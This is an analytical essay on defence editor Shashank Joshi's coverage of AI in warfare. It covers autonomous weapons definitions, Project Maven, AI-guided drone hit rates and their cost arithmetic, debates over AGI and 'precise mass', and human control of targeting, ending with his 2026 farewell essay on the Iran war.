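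Hayman's tests would answer Lubell's objection only if they included the cases that worried Lubell, such as a wounded soldier slumped over a rifle, and the briefing gives no details of the tests. Hayman opposed letting machines strike without human approval because when they made mistakes, the mistakes were horrible. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, offered a narrower defence. He thought the important use would be sinking landing craft in the Taiwan Strait, where targets have distinctive signatures, and he conceded that AI would help least in urban fighting like that in Gaza. The objections about children and surrender are much weaker at sea, but Luckey sold such weapons and so had an interest in choosing that example.

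The briefing also explained why regulation had stalled. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that chooses its target from a general profile, such as any tank. That would cover many drones in Ukraine. Britain uses a much narrower definition, reserving the term "fully" autonomous for weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Armies also had a reason not to wait for rules, since an army that uses AI to find and hit targets faster may force its enemy to use AI too.

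Sir Chris Deverell, a retired British general, said that the penetration of AI in Britain's defence ministry was "almost zero", though the briefing includes no measurement to support his judgement. The ministry did have Project Spotter, which used neural networks to find objects in satellite images, but another British general had told the House of Lords in 2023 that such systems were still mostly in research and development. StormCloud's second version had received only £10m. An officer on the project said that Britain would have spent more than £100m and deployed the system within weeks or months if it had been at war or genuinely expected to be.

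The briefing expressed less concern about China than the 2019 leader had. American officials were less worried about China's access to data, and one study found that the two countries were giving similar attention to similar military uses of AI. *The future of combat*, an unsigned leader, made a bolder claim about the technology, that machine intelligence was about to become pivotal in war.

### Maven and the war with Iran

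*The Economist*'s view of Project Maven changed considerably. In 2019 the paper described it as a way of coping with too much drone footage. In its 2024 briefing, the paper said Maven was producing large volumes of detections but still struggled with partly hidden weapons. By 2026, according to Foreign Affair's Newsletter, it was calling the Maven Smart System "the most important military system you have never heard of".

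The newsletter describes the system as Palantir's work, built on Claude, a family of AI models from the American company Anthropic. Claude must have been added later, because Project Maven began in 2017 and Anthropic was not founded until 2021. Its use in a targeting system made the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic a military matter as well as a commercial one. The description of Maven has no byline, so it too is part of the paper's coverage and can't safely be attributed to Joshi.

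His signed writing on the war with Iran, which broke out in 2026, is easier to identify. A list of new articles from the library of Cairn University, an American college, includes an issue of his newsletter from 23 March headlined "Trump is scrambling for options in Iran" (Cairn University, 2026). The headline suggests that the issue was more about presidential strategy than AI.

### Newsletter, video and espionage

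That newsletter was the War Room, which Joshi wrote every week from 2023 to 2026 for more than 120,000 subscribers, according to RUSI. It let him write regularly under his own name while AI was becoming more prominent in the paper's defence coverage. His last dispatch was about how conflict had changed during his time in the job. The Economist's listing for an audio version, *Signing off from The War Room*, gives its topics as defence technology, the war in Ukraine and modern warfare, and doesn't mention AI. The listing refers to Joshi only as "our defence editor", but The Economist's *New world of warcraft*, a podcast about the same eight years, names him among its guests.

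Joshi's monthly video podcast, Inside Defence, is part of a newer attempt to put the paper's writers on screen. *Economist video strategy* (Tobitt, 2026) describes it as one of four monthly shows within Economist Insider, a video and newsletter service that started in October 2025 after 50 pilot recordings. Tani reports that the company spent millions of pounds on the project, partly to make anonymous journalists recognisable. Joshi's guests have included military leaders, NATO's secretary-general and a chief of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. RUSI's account of the show mentions no episode on AI, and Insider covers technology in a separate programme, Inside Tech.

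RUSI also credits him with a special report on the future of espionage, which should count as signed work. But RUSI gives only the report's subject and does not mention AI.

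## What he argues about AI in war, and who disagrees

Joshi gave his fullest account of AI in war in February 2025, first in a speech in Paris and then in a joint interview with Michael Horowitz. Horowitz had recently left the Pentagon, where he worked on new military technology under Joe Biden. Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, interviewed them on 26 February, by his account in *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

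### Insight, autonomy and decision support

In Schneider's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Joshi sorts military AI into three uses. Insight is intelligence work, such as searching satellite images for Russian tanks. Autonomy means a machine acts with little or no supervision, for example by finding its way to a place or steering itself into a target. Decision support means helping commanders organise and coordinate their forces. "Battle algorithm" had used much the same division in 2019.

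He thought decision support might change war the most, though few people outside the military profession understand it. It could be as simple as connecting the sensors and weapons of a single company of soldiers. His large-scale example was the American headquarters that had spent three years helping Ukraine combine phone records, radio signals and radar images into a single picture, so that commanders could act faster than the Russians. A better picture could improve the use of every weapon an army has, while terminal guidance improves only one drone's attack.

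His best example came later, in his farewell essay for The Economist, *The dangerous delusion of modern warfare* (2026, also circulated as *WARS ARE HARD TO WIN*). Just before Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine moved many of its air defences, and Russia's first strikes hit the empty sites. Joshi argued that if Russia had updated its targets faster, it might have destroyed the relocated weapons and changed the course of the war. Nobody can test that claim, and he had much better figures to support his argument about autonomy.

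### What a better hit rate is worth

Ukrainian pilots told Joshi that elite units hit their targets with up to 70–75% of their first-person-view (FPV) drones. Average pilots managed perhaps 15–20%, partly because they never knew when jamming would cut the signal. With AI steering the last few hundred metres, and in some cases the last two kilometres, he put the rate above 80% after about half an hour's training.

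Joshi said this changed the cost of each kill but did not work out by how much. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of drones per hit is one divided by the hit rate. Guidance saves money if it multiplies the hit rate by more than it multiplies the price of a drone. The table applies this to his figures, using 80% as the hit rate with guidance.

| Drone flown by | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Break-even price of a guided drone |
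| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average pilot | 15–20% | 5–6.7 | 4–5.3 times the unguided price |
| Elite pilot | 70–75% | 1.3–1.4 | 1.07–1.14 times the unguided price |
| AI over the last stretch | 80% | 1.25 | |

Guidance saves money for an average pilot even if it triples the price of the drone. It saves an elite pilot almost nothing on drones, but it lets an army replace its losses with recruits who need half an hour's training. Joshi thought this mattered especially in Europe, where armies are small and have few reserves.

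His hit rate for guided drones came from the companies and other groups building the systems, which benefit from a high figure. It also isn't clear which drones they counted. If they left out drones that crashed or lost their signal before the software locked on, and half of all drones failed that way, the true hit rate would be 40%. The army would then need 2.5 drones per hit, and the break-even price against an average pilot would fall to 2–2.7 times the price of an unguided drone.

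Other estimates from early 2025 were close to his. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think-tank CSIS, put the success rate of drone strikes at around 10–20% without autonomous navigation and 70–80% with it. Breaking Defense (2025) reported the same figures that March. The CSIS report added that the strikes were not very precise, and that Ukrainian forces often expected a drone to land within a reasonable distance of the target. Its author, Kateryna Bondar, is a former adviser to Ukraine's government, so she and Joshi may have drawn on some of the same people.

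The technology has spread since then. According to Trench Art, AI guidance reached short-range FPVs on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a Russian Telegram channel that put the success rate of one such drone, the Hornet, above 80%. A Russian channel has little reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian weapon's success, but the figure may be too high because drones that fail on the way are harder for it to count than those that arrive.

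The larger totals don't settle the question either. Ukraine's defence minister claimed 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, all confirmed on video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*, but calculating a hit rate also requires the number of launches. Small Wars Journal (2026) found in May that FPVs still struggled to be reliably effective and that the data were fragmentary. I'd trust the direction of Joshi's claim more than the exact 80%. Records of every launch by similar units against similar targets, with and without guidance, would give a firm answer.

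### Whether AGI would bring a decisive advantage

Schneider told his guests that some technology executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, as a new Manhattan Project. In his account, they believe war would never be the same once one country had AGI. This may overstate Amodei's view. When introducing the interview, Schneider praised Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" for exploring the bottlenecks in biotechnology, and someone who takes bottlenecks seriously doesn't necessarily expect everything to change at once.

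Horowitz doubted the idea but gave a good argument for it. If AGI amounted to 10,000 Einsteins who never tired, it might produce materials that hide aircraft from radar, batteries that make laser weapons practical, or sensors that find submarines. The sensors could be the most dangerous, because an enemy that could track all of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines might not need any other breakthrough.

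Horowitz countered that AGI may have no clear moment of arrival, because AI could keep improving while people argue about what counts. This is true, but steady progress could still give one country a decisive lead if its rivals stayed far enough behind.

His argument that inventing a technology does not put it into an army's hands is stronger. The Replicator initiative, which he helped to drive, moved about 0.05% of the American defence budget into thousands of cheap autonomous systems, and even that took more than 40 briefings to Congress. He feared that American companies would lead in AI while China's armed forces adopted it faster. But a government that expected to lose a war might move much more quickly, as Ukraine has.

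Horowitz also thought China was unlikely to attack the United States to stop it reaching AGI. To do so, China would have to believe that AGI was a finish line, that coming second was worthless, and that it knew what to hit and when. Schneider shared his doubts about the finish line and about whether China would know what to hit and when. He added that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how a rival could catch up within months.

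When asked what advanced AI might make possible, Joshi offered his three uses, which Schneider suggested Amodei might find "weak sauce". Joshi did not predict when AGI would arrive or say whether it would be decisive. His view of adoption was close to Horowitz's. He explained that Ukraine could build drones quickly because it had relaxed its safety rules, bought Chinese parts and put its software industry to work on the war, none of which Western governments could easily copy.

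In November 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that America led China in AI but was still catching up on drones, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* (2026). That fits Horowitz's worry, although Michael was also criticising the administration in which Horowitz had served. His remark doesn't show how much AGI itself could do. The clearest evidence for a sudden advantage would be a weapon or sensor that one country fielded within months of inventing it and its rivals could neither copy nor counter.

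### Replacing old weapons or joining them

Horowitz believes war has entered an era of "precise mass", his term for large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. For about 40 years, armies paid more and more for each precise weapon. Better software and manufacturing have reversed that trend. He cited an American request for long-range cruise missiles at $150,000–300,000 each, whereas some existing ones cost more than $1m.

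Joshi agreed that armies were getting more capability per dollar, but asked whether the gain was as large for complex weapons. Small drones use parts from consumer electronics. A long-range, jet-powered missile that has to evade air defences benefits less from that industry. Horowitz replied that cheap weapons don't each have to get through, because an army can fire them in salvoes to wear down the defences and clear a path for a better missile.

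That is an argument for a high-low mix, which Joshi also favours. Both men still expected drones to replace some existing weapons. Joshi thought that cheap attack drones could replace anti-tank missiles unless the missiles changed too. He was less sure that drones could replace artillery, even though they were by then causing most of the casualties in Ukraine.

Others go much further. Matt Van Wagenen, a recently retired American general, told Joshi for the farewell essay that future formations would be "wildly unmanned". Ilya Sekirin, a Ukrainian drone operator, asked why anyone would send a tank when the same money buys dozens of ground robots with attack drones to support them. By May 2026 drones had replaced artillery as the preferred weapon in most sectors of the front, according to Small Wars Journal.

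William Owen, who edits *Military Strategy Magazine* and advises the British army, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that Israeli equipment and training would make $3,000 FPV drones "mostly, if not completely, irrelevant" against an army of Russian or Ukrainian quality. Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University, thinks the sensor revolution is easy to exaggerate and that lasers and other defences may shift the balance again.

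The essay has evidence for both camps. In 2025 a Ukrainian brigade needed more than 60 FPVs to stop two heavily modified tanks, and one would have got through if its gearbox had not failed. When India and Pakistan fought that year, piloted jets with long-range missiles carried out the most serious strikes. But Israel, with complete control of the air over Lebanon, still had to clear villages on foot, and Hizbullah's drones caused casualties. The Israelis kept advancing, which slightly supports Owen's case.

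Joshi's emphasis had changed by 2026. He had warned the Lords in 2024 against buying "shiny drones", but he now wrote that armies outside these wars were more likely to be spending too little on the new methods than too much. He also teased "have-it-all generals" who talk about a high-low mix while their ministries go on buying the old equipment. The idea of a mix is hard to disprove until someone specifies the proportions, and Joshi had admitted to Horowitz that he was struggling with them.

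Rob Lee, an expert on the war in Ukraine, expected Ukraine to carry out successful armoured attacks in 2026 by first blinding and shelling Russian drone crews in one small area. If such attacks work repeatedly, tanks are still useful. If they fail even when the drone crews are out of action, Sekirin has the better argument.

### Cities and autonomous fighters

Joshi was more cautious about autonomy in cities, and worried about places such as Tallinn, Taipei, Gaza and Beirut. Like Palmer Luckey, he expected it to work much better against ships in the Taiwan Strait. He thought parts of the Donbas were similarly simple because almost anything that moves there is a Russian military vehicle. Horowitz agreed about cities, saying they were the last place he would expect to see autonomous weapons.

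Alerts from target-recognition software are much less reliable where military vehicles are rare. To take an invented example, suppose that software recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 5% of civilian ones for military. Where 90 out of 100 vehicles are military, more than 99% of its alerts are correct. Where only one in 100 is military, about 16% are correct, and the rest are for civilian vehicles. A commander can therefore learn very little from an 80% hit rate at the front about how a system would perform in a city, where the important figure is how often it picks the wrong target. Independent trials in crowded streets that published this figure would be far more useful.

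The argument about autonomous fighter aircraft is mostly about when they will be viable. Joshi said the Royal Air Force believed this would not happen before 2040, and he wondered whether that estimate was "ultra conservative". Horowitz thought armed forces were probably underestimating AI, but might be right about how long it takes to design and build an aircraft.

Software can improve a lot while an aircraft is being designed, so the RAF could be right about the date even if it is wrong about the AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can take a goal and carry out the whole mission by itself, although Russia's V2U has come closest. A fighter that completed realistic missions with its communication links jammed would show that the software was ready. Joshi argued that governments can't wait for such a demonstration because they have to choose their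 aircraft for 2040 now.

### Keeping people in control

In Paris on 10 February 2025, Joshi spoke at the military talks alongside the AI Action Summit. The French Ministry of Defence's *AI Action Summit* lists his half-hour session as "AI on the Battlefield Today". *Paris AI Action Summit* (Tilenni, 2025) reports that he raised three problems: soldiers need training, the same weapon may behave differently in different settings, and the line between intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) and command and control is blurring.

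The hardest line to draw is between finding targets and deciding which to strike. Software that finds 500 possible targets is doing intelligence work. But if it also ranks them and a hurried commander strikes those at the top, the ranking has in effect become the decision, even though a person gave the order. The 2024 dispute over Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, was partly about this.

Kateryna Bondar explains in Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that Ukraine has not yet deployed "killer robots", but Joshi was worried about systems in which a person does approve the strike. A better answer to his concern is that commanders can keep control by setting limits beforehand on the kinds of target, the area and the acceptable harm to civilians. That works only if the software applies the limits reliably and somebody checks.

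The farewell essay gives an idea of how many targets there are to check. It puts America's rate in the Iran war at 400 a day. An American general in Europe wants his unit to develop at least 1,500 a day, which a colleague called beyond "human scope". Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, reports that the system may be able to produce 5,000 a day with the help of large language models. If an officer spent half an hour on each target, checking 400 a day would take 25 officers working eight-hour shifts, and checking 5,000 would take more than 300.

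More officers would not solve everything. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) argue in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* that armies increasingly fight a one-dimensional digital picture of the enemy. An officer who checks a target against the same picture may repeat the software's mistake. Armies could measure their control by recording how often officers reject the software's suggestions and how many planted errors officers catch in exercises.

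### The farewell essay

The essay appeared on 28 May 2026 under the heading "Easier to start, harder to win". Joshi argued that sensors, precision weapons and networks have made battlefields more transparent, though never completely. He warned against crediting a weapon with advantages that come from the system around it. For example, jamming had made TB2 drones less effective in Ukraine and cut the hit rate of Excalibur shells from 70% to 6% within months. Germany beat France in 1940 because it combined tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft more effectively, though its tanks were neither larger nor superior.

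The systems can be clumsy. British targeting uses more than 270 applications on 20 computer systems, and some can exchange data only through a person who rolls a swivel chair from one terminal to another.

Joshi's other main argument was that striking more targets is not a strategy. America hit 13,000 targets in Iran and Israel hit thousands more, yet according to American intelligence Iran still had about 70% of its missiles and 75% of its launchers. He asked whether hitting 4,000 targets a day would have achieved proportionately more than hitting 400, and compared counting targets to counting bodies in the Vietnam war.

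The missile figures came from an American official quoted in *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran Can Outlast Trump’s Hormuz Blockade for Months* (Strobel, Hudson and Nakashima, 2026). The official also said that Iran had repaired some missiles and finished building others. The 70% therefore describes what Iran had in May, and the bombing may have destroyed or disabled more than 30% of the original stock. The strikes may have been somewhat more effective than Joshi suggested, but Iran's quick recovery supports his broader point.

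Donald Trump gave a very different figure, saying Iran had kept only 18% or 19% of its missiles. The Pentagon attacked later reports of Iran's recovery without disputing specific details, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran deja vu*. The Pentagon's best case predates the essay. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that American forces had destroyed about 80% of Iran's air defences. More than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets had appeared during the fighting, and General Caine credited command and control and good intelligence for how quickly his forces hit them.

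Published responses to the essay have been friendlier. Small Wars Journal's *The Dangerous Delusion of the Knock-Out Blow* (2026) summarised it approvingly, though it wrongly treated the 13,000 as a combined total of American and Israeli strikes. The Economist's newsletter, *Smart tech is making war a dumber choice*, credits Joshi with the accompanying leader too, which argued that technology has worsened the odds for countries that start wars of choice. In 2010 he had worried that drones made it easier to use force abroad, but he was now more concerned with how cheap weapons helped the other side resist.

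Iran is an imperfect test of Joshi's argument about targeting, because he doubted that Trump had ever properly defined his objectives, and no rate of strikes can achieve an undefined objective. His example of Russia's missed air defences also shows that faster targeting can matter a great deal when a commander knows what destroying the targets is meant to achieve.
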